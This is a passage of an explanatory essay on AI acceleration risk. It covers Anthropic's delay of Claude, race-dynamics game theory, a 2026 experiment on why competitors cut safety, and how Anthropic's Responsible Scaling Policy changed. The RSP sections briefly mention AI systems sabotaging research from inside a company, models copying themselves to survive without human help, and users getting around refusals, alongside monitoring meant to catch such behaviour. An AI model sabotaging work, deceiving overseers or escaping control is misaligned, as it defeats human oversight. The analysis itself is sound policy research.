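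The explanations are compatible, since a company that delays a launch to avoid a race can use the model for research in the meantime. But most of the evidence for the arms-race motive is what Amodei said later, and he had an interest in presenting his company as cautious.

An unreleased model from the same year appears under the codename "Unreleased 2022" in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, METR noted that Anthropic had supplied the codenames and uses different ones internally. The newspaper's report doesn't give this model's size, training date or purpose. It may be the Claude of spring 2022, which Anthropic could call unreleased if the Claude it launched in 2023 was a later version, or it may equally be a different model that never went on sale.

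### Why a company worried about speed builds frontier models

Anthropic's argument in *Core views* starts from a forecast that rapid AI progress would continue. The forecast rested partly on scaling laws, which Anthropic's founders had helped to develop and which describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models had also been growing about tenfold a year, and training them still cost far less than the biggest scientific projects, such as the Hubble Space Telescope. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated and "not the ones we hope for".

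The company also expected the use of AI in AI research to create feedback loops that would accelerate AI development. It saw the beginnings of these loops in models that made researchers more productive by writing code.

Anthropic then argued that safety research needs the most capable models, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by checking its answers against written principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to work with them to prove it.

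Besides access to models, Anthropic wanted to be able to put new safety research into working systems quickly, and it hoped to influence others. If safety methods also made models more valuable to customers, rival developers would have a commercial reason to invest in them. If safety turned out to be close to impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that governments and other institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. The company acknowledged that, until very powerful systems exist, a world in which safety is unattainable might look like one in which it is easy. Anthropic might then raise the alarm late, when it had the most to lose by doing so.

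Anthropic promised limited restraint in return, but did not promise to stay behind its competitors. It would generally not publish its capability research and would be careful with demonstrations. It would not deliberately train dangerous traits, such as deception, into models able to do serious harm. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate them.

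### One more racer

The obvious objection is that a safety-minded company at the frontier still adds to the competitive pressure, and its own need for money gives it reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found the argument unpersuasive for similar reasons. He wrote that the essay does not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Nor, in his view, does it explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work.

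Anthropic had at least acknowledged the trade-off, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. Its implicit reply to the objection is that others would build the models anyway, so one more developer speeds up development only slightly but can greatly affect the quality of safeguards.

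The worked example of the unprotected gap, in which a capability is four years away and its safeguards need five, shows what this reply requires. If a new entrant makes capability research 5 per cent faster, the capability arrives after about 3.8 years and the gap grows from one year to about 1.2. The entrant then has to shorten the work on safeguards by about 0.2 years, or 4 per cent, just to undo its own effect. That may be easy for a company with many safety researchers. But the improvement must reach whichever developer gets to the capability first. If that developer ignores Anthropic's research, the gap stays at 1.2 years, so Matuschak's question about other labs is central to the argument.

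How much Anthropic's entry affected the speed of AI development is just as uncertain. Its founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Without Anthropic, some of its researchers would probably have built models for OpenAI or Google, so some of their work would have happened anyway. But a separate company creates competition that the same people would not have created as employees of a rival.

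The argument for research access supports training frontier models but not selling them, which Anthropic went on to do. In 2022 the company showed that it could study Claude without putting it on the market. Selling a model helps pay for the next one and lets the company see how the model performs in ordinary use. The revenue is a financial incentive of the kind that Matuschak wanted Anthropic to discuss.

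### A costly signal, and a quarrel at OpenAI

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company that claims to be cautious means it. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner addressed this problem in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They studied costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it broke its word. Anyone can make a promise that is harmless to break, so a costly signal is better evidence of intent.

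They distinguished four ways of paying:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are part of the commitment from the start, such as the price of building a test facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as when a developer submits to continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender may recover them over time.

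Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost, since the company gave up possible revenue. They argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a comparable product, showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. They thought OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had worked less well as a signal. Researchers valued its account of the model's risks, but the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. This fits the paper's general finding that signals from one sender can contradict each other.

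The comparison probably gives Anthropic too much credit. Few people outside the company knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so holding it back could signal little to others. Anthropic described the delay in *Core views* only when it was already deploying the model. OpenAI had also held back GPT-4, partly because of acceleration, so the two companies treated their strongest models more alike than the comparison suggests. The main difference was that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic may also have recovered some of what it lost by waiting, if a reputation for restraint later helped it hire researchers and win cautious customers.

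Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board, so an OpenAI director had co-written a comparison that favoured a competitor. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her about the paper. He had also told colleagues by email that it was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

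The quarrel over *Decoding Intentions* is poor evidence that the board split over acceleration risk. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors after the paper's publication to push her off the board, but she also said that the directors were by then already talking seriously about firing him. On her account, the quarrel deepened an existing distrust. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, said he was disappointed by her remarks and cited an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

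### Claude 3 Opus and the promise people remembered

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers, including GPT-4, on most of the common benchmarks. Some people who had followed the company closely saw this as a broken promise, because they had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

One of them described discussing the company's policy at some length with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and study the best of them in private. It would release only second-best models to the public, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. The first two generations of Claude seemed to him to fit this policy. His recollection lends some support to Amodei's later account of the delay, because the conversation was a month before ChatGPT came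 out. But he published it only after the dispute had begun.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2023, but had been close to the AI safety community for much longer, wrote that they had basically never heard of such a policy before the release of Claude 3. Another participant replied that a different employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, but the first employee disputed that summary. One commenter suspected that a hope had turned into a promise as people passed it on. He doubted that Anthropic had made such a commitment, because he thought commercial pressure would always have made it hard to keep.

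*Core views* leaves unclear whether Anthropic meant waiting for the gap to narrow as a rule for future releases or as an account of a single decision. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made its restraint depend on safety standards rather than on its competitors' progress.

It is also unclear whether Claude 3 Opus broke the rule that people remembered. The frontier can mean the best model on sale or the best in existence, and OpenAI may well have had stronger models in development. Even among models on sale, Opus's lead was uncertain. Anthropic's main comparison used OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4.

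Based on the surviving evidence, some people probably came away from talks with senior staff believing that Anthropic would not lead with its releases. Nobody has published a record of the conversations, so it is unclear whether those staff described a binding commitment, a plan or only their current practice. It is also unclear how many people invested in Anthropic or took jobs there because of what they had heard. Critics argued that if the company had gained money and talent from an ambiguous promise, it should not escape the consequences of breaking it. That standard is reasonable, but applying it would require knowing who relied on which statements.

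### What the delay cost, and whether it slowed anyone

Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it. The claim is plausible, because ChatGPT had little competition in its first months. But it assumes that a little-known startup could have won over the public and served millions of users as quickly as OpenAI did.

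In exchange, he told the podcast, "probably the world gained a few months". The gain was at most five months. If Anthropic could have released Claude at the beginning of July 2022, the public race might have started five months before ChatGPT began it. If Claude had first needed six months of safety work, as GPT-4 did, it would have come out in January 2023, and holding it back would not have delayed the race at all. The rest of the wait, from December to March, can't have achieved much, because Google had already declared its code red.

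Any months gained by holding Claude back were also less valuable than a research pause of the same length, because OpenAI was finishing GPT-4 in the meantime. They helped safeguards catch up only to the extent that Anthropic and others used the time for safety work.

Claude may not have stayed secret, either. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot of its own. If they are right, news of Claude helped to bring about the launch that Anthropic was trying not to provoke. A participant in the later debate about Anthropic's promises guessed there was about a 30 per cent chance that a demonstration of Claude was a substantial reason for developing ChatGPT at all. Holding the model back may still have been better than releasing it, because a successful product would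 probably have alarmed Google as well as OpenAI.

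## Race models and a 2026 experiment on why competitors cut safety

A developer may believe that speed is dangerous and still speed up, because slowing down alone gives away the lead and removes only part of the danger. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Amodei compared Anthropic's delay of Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, but other games could also describe AI developers' situation, and they call for different remedies.

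### A two-company example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally capable companies each choose whether to hold back or rush. A company that rushes alone wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. The chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one rushes and 40 per cent if both do. Each company loses an amount *L* in a disaster, so its expected payoff is its prize minus the chance of disaster times *L*. At *L* = 20, a company that rushes alone expects 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, and the other expects 0 − 4 = −4. The table gives company A's payoff first.

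| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −4, 6 |
| A rushes | 6, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets −3 by rushing and −4 by holding back. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both companies rush, even though neither has misjudged the danger, and each expects to lose 3 when both could have gained 3 by holding back.

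The result depends on *L*. Rushing always improves a company's prize by 5. If its rival holds back, rushing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only when *L* is below 50. If the rival rushes, it adds 20 points and is worthwhile only when *L* is below 25. Rushing is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does when *L* is below 25, and holding back is when *L* is above 50. Between 25 and 50, each company does better by doing the opposite of its rival. At *L* = 40, for example, a company does better by rushing only if it thinks the chance that its rival will rush is below 25 per cent, so reassuring it that the rival is cautious makes rushing more attractive.

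Companies act on what they believe about *L*, so changing that belief can change the game. If both became convinced that they would lose 60 in a disaster rather than 20, each would hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty. But if only one is convinced, the other still rushes, and the speed of the race depends on the less worried company.

A very worried company may also rush if it fears its rival leading alone. Suppose each company would lose a further 5 if that happened, perhaps because it trusts the other less with the technology. If its rival rushes, a company then gains 10 by rushing too, before counting the added risk. This makes rushing worthwhile up to *L* = 50, so the middle range disappears. At *L* = 40 both companies now rush and expect −11 each, although they would expect 1 each if both held back.

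The table also assumes that neither company's choice affects the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is in a competitor's own interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If B will rush when A does and hold back otherwise, A's choice at *L* = 20 is between 3 and −3.

### When each company wants to match the other

In more elaborate models, too, the size of the danger affects whether firms race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what is safe. The firms race when the risk is low, but only pacing (deliberately limiting speed) is stable when it is high. In between, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, depending on what each firm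 expects the other to do.

This middle range differs from the one in the two-company example, where each company wants to do the opposite of its rival, because the second company to rush adds a different amount of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which stopping is permanent and only the leader's technology creates risk. A firm that stops while its rival continues gives up profit without making anyone safer, so at high risk it wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

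The two-company example behaves similarly if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether one company rushes or both do. Rushing is then the best reply to a rusher at any *L*, but when *L* is above 50, the best reply to a company that holds back is to hold back too. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to describe such a game in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In this game, trusting a competitor to hold back gives a company a reason to do the same, whereas in the example's original middle range it gives the company a reason to rush.

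### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

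A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it does not care who wins.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by 0.3. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. At full enmity it would do so for any chance of success, because the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than 0.3 if it is to stay ahead, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At half enmity the leader can go up to 0.6, because the second team would rather let it win than take the greater risk needed to beat it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to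 a maximum of 1. A larger lead allows more caution, and Anthropic's 2026 decision to make any pause depend on a significant lead follows the same logic.

The table shows the chance of disaster for *μ* = 1.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At that value, the largest possible difference in capability counts one and a half times as much as dropping all precautions.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
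|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows any capabilities, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being careless than it would in a race between two. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at one half and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

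In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to drop precautions. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to respond to a breach of an agreement. Real developers choose repeatedly, which favours openness once they have an agreement to enforce. Without one, revealing how close the race is could still make it more dangerous.

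Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only part of acceleration risk. It explains why safety standards might fall, but it does not include time, so it cannot show whether competition makes dangerous systems arrive sooner or how much less time there would be to develop safeguards.

### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model centred on speed and the length of the race. Two teams work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. An unsafe team moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, so the model predicts which behaviour will spread.

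When the prize is close and large, two conditions matter. If every team is unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it with a probability of only 1 − *p*. They would all do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe behaviour spreads without regulation only if the setback is more likely than that:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 comes from adding up each strategy's winnings against safe and unsafe opponents. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, so its total is three times as large, and it earns this *s* times as fast.

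If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe work spreads and leaves the teams better off, so a rule against it would cost them money. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe work spreads even though the teams would all gain if they were all safe, so regulation can help. Above 78 per cent, safety spreads without a rule. The range in which regulation helps widens with more teams, because it is more likely that some team will be unsafe and win.

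If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and Han and colleagues find that teams may be more cautious than is good for them. Regulators would then need to encourage some risk-taking, so a rule that helps in a short race could do harm in a long one.

These conclusions count only the teams' welfare. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share a setback, and the results for short races stayed the same. But the public still bore none of the loss in that version. If people outside the companies are harmed too, regulation may be worthwhile well below 33 per cent, unless the public gains enough from earlier technology to offset the harm.

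### The 2026 experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people played a game based on this kind of model. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent were South African.

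Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choice, earnings, risk and position. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.

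If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could have a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

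The table compares expected earnings over a whole game with what participants did from the second round on. A player who always played safe against an opponent who always played unsafe could expect to earn only 5.4 units.

| Maximum chance of setback | Each player, both always safe | Each player, both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
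| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

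The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Members of this group chose Unsafe more often than people in the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that risk deters people, because the groups played at different times and differed in nationality. Once the researchers controlled for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

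The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent played unsafe as after the opponent played safe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. There, the odds for a participant who had just played safe were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were inclined to take risks from the start.

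Fernández Domingos and Han also found that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those ahead. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely significant when they allowed for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when they did not (*p* = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe choice, they estimated that those ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again.

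### From a game to a company

Fear of falling behind may explain why laggards chose Unsafe, but so may the experiment's rules. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a losing player risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it brought a win or a tie. A company in second place that cuts its testing can still harm itself and the public.

The game also made unsafe play attractive without any race. In a single round, two unsafe players earned twice as much as two safe ones, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would earn less. Playing safe together paid better only over the whole game, and only at the two higher risk levels. Some participants may simply have followed the earnings they saw after each round.

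Everyone in the experiment had a rival and the same incentive to win, so the results cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. A comparison group that worked alone or had a smaller prize would test that more directly. The findings about opponents and position were also exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading these findings as cause and effect.

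A company decides through executives, boards and safety staff, and has far more at stake than the experiment's participants, whose bonus was at most £5. It must also guess what its rivals are doing, whereas participants could see each other's choices. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT fits the pattern of competitors taking risks when they fall behind, but one company's reaction cannot make up for the weak experimental result.

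### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep spending an acceptable amount on safety while still competing. Every condition except trust has a number in the two-company example at *L* = 20.

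| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to hold back | The estimated chance that it will |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both hold back | 3 each |
| Low exposure | A company that holds back alone loses little | −4 |
| Low advantage | A company that rushes alone gains little | 6 |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both rush | −3 each |

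Trust alone would not help in this example, because a company certain that its rival would hold back would still rush to get 6 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 3 for rushing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. A reward of 4 for joint restraint would raise the 3 to 7. Trust would then determine the choice, because a company would hold back if it thought its rival more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that greater trust can reduce cooperation in games where each side wants to do the opposite of the other, as the companies do when *L* is between 25 and 50.

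Customers can change these payoffs by paying more for safe products, courts by making companies pay for harm, and governments by fining companies that neglect safety or forbidding them to do so. Repeated dealings also make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. A close race makes cooperation harder by increasing what a company can gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but note that in other industries later entrants often do better by learning from the pioneer. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to rush.

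An agreement of this kind would protect safety budgets without necessarily slowing AI development. Voluntary rules also need enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

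## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promise to pause

A company can also hold itself to a safety standard without waiting for its competitors to agree. Anthropic tried this in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that requires specific safeguards at each level of AI capability. The first version included a promise to pause. Anthropic later added a threshold for the speed of AI progress, and in February 2026 it made the promise depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

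### The promise of 2023

Anthropic graded models by how dangerous their abilities were and matched each grade, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), with a set of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next level of risk. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company's own announcement, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, was a little less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran Anthropic's ability to comply.

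In the worked example of the unprotected gap, the promise would have required Anthropic to pause for one year, or for 1.8 years if only capability research went 25 per cent faster. A longer gap meant a longer pause, so the rule accounted for acceleration without anyone having to measure it. But it did not bind other developers, and Anthropic itself judged how dangerous its models were and how strong its safeguards were.

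The promise also gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to finish the safeguards, since they could not train the next model without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

Anthropic backed away from smaller promises before it backed away from the promise to pause. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not published the tests meant to warn of ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated. Anthropic had dropped the commitment two months earlier, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. In May it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.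 It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from many users getting around a model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

Anthropic gave a decent reason for each change, but both changes made the policy easier to satisfy at about the time the company reached the level in question. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the central rule that the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place, although it could use interim measures if the full set was not ready.

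### How speed became a threshold

The 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic added one for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that such systems could bring rapid advances, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks", which is close to a definition of acceleration risk.

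In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. At the lower level, Anthropic worried less about speed than about sabotage by an AI system working inside the company, so that level concerned misalignment as much as acceleration.

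Anthropic revised the measure of acceleration in April 2026 and again on 8 July. It acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold, which was meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### The definition of July 2026

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

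An acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects that overall AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be twice the fastest the company has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The cause must also make even greater acceleration likely if the trend continues.

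Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective gain. Two such years would multiply to an 81-fold gain, so a company would have to achieve that in one year to have doubled its rate. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because engineers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run their experiments.

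The requirement of three generations prevents a single exceptional release from setting the baseline. The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast before the evidence is available. The word "plausible" sets a low standard of proof and applies only to the cause, so Anthropic can count a doubling without proving that AI caused it.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the two baselines work together. In this example, the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much is 10 points a year on some index of capability.

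| | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Against expected pace | Against fastest past pace | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 10 | 20 | 2× | 2× | Met |
| The company buys many more chips, and AI helps somewhat | 16 | 24 | 1.5× | 2.4× | Not met |
| Other sources of progress dry up, and AI makes up the loss | 5 | 10 | 2× | 1× | Not met |

Anthropic made the July revision to settle the case in the last row. It argued that if AI only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, the trend may well continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. That forecast is sensible, but under the revision AI could account for half of all progress without meeting the threshold. If the other sources then recovered, for instance because a new chip factory opened, the pace could jump with little warning.

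Progress is faster in the case with many more chips than in the case that meets the threshold, so safety researchers and legislators have even less time to prepare. Anthropic's definition singles out AI-driven acceleration because it can lead to further acceleration. The definition does not measure acceleration risk as a whole.

### Testing an ability and testing a rate

Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons concern what an individual model enables certain kinds of people to do. A model meets the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. It meets the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least on the scale of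 COVID-19. Anthropic has no such threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one, which is also defined by an ability, in this case finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

Evaluators can test an ability in a few weeks. They might give one group of science graduates the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group plans a harmless substitute for the real task. Such trials are expensive and their results can be disputed, but each one covers a single model and can finish before that model is released.

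Measuring the rate of progress requires more than one model. The company needs scores for several generations of models on a common scale, an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and new chips. Nobody can directly observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, because it did use AI.

The evidence also comes late. If a company finishes a model every three months and needs three models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release, it takes nine months to confirm a doubling in its pace of progress. By then it has made 18 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic warned investors of this problem in the documents for its stock market listing, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 26 October the company wrote that it might not notice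 a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. By 10 November it had concluded that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

The thresholds also require different safeguards. A developer can do a lot to keep a model from helping someone make biological weapons by training it to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who its customers are. These measures don't affect acceleration when the company's own researchers use the model as intended.

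### What Anthropic owes at the threshold

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It wants its internal testers to become better at getting round its models' safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this last goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with its outside testers' work on biological weapons.

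These measures address theft, sabotage and hidden faults, all of which matter more when research is fast, but none of them limits the speed of research. The policy thus treats rapid progress as a reason for better protection against misuse and misalignment, much as Google DeepMind did in its 2025 paper on technical safety.

Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. It says every developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither thieves backed by a leading state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. But Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

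### Version 3.0 and the significant lead

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced the separation between plans and recommendations. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argued that society's safety depends on the combined actions of all developers. It said that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

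An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains commitments that depend on competitors. In the July wording, they apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so this threshold also determines when any duty to pause begins.

If Anthropic has or will very soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at this level have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay for as long as that takes. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar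 cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Since April 2026, Anthropic has said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

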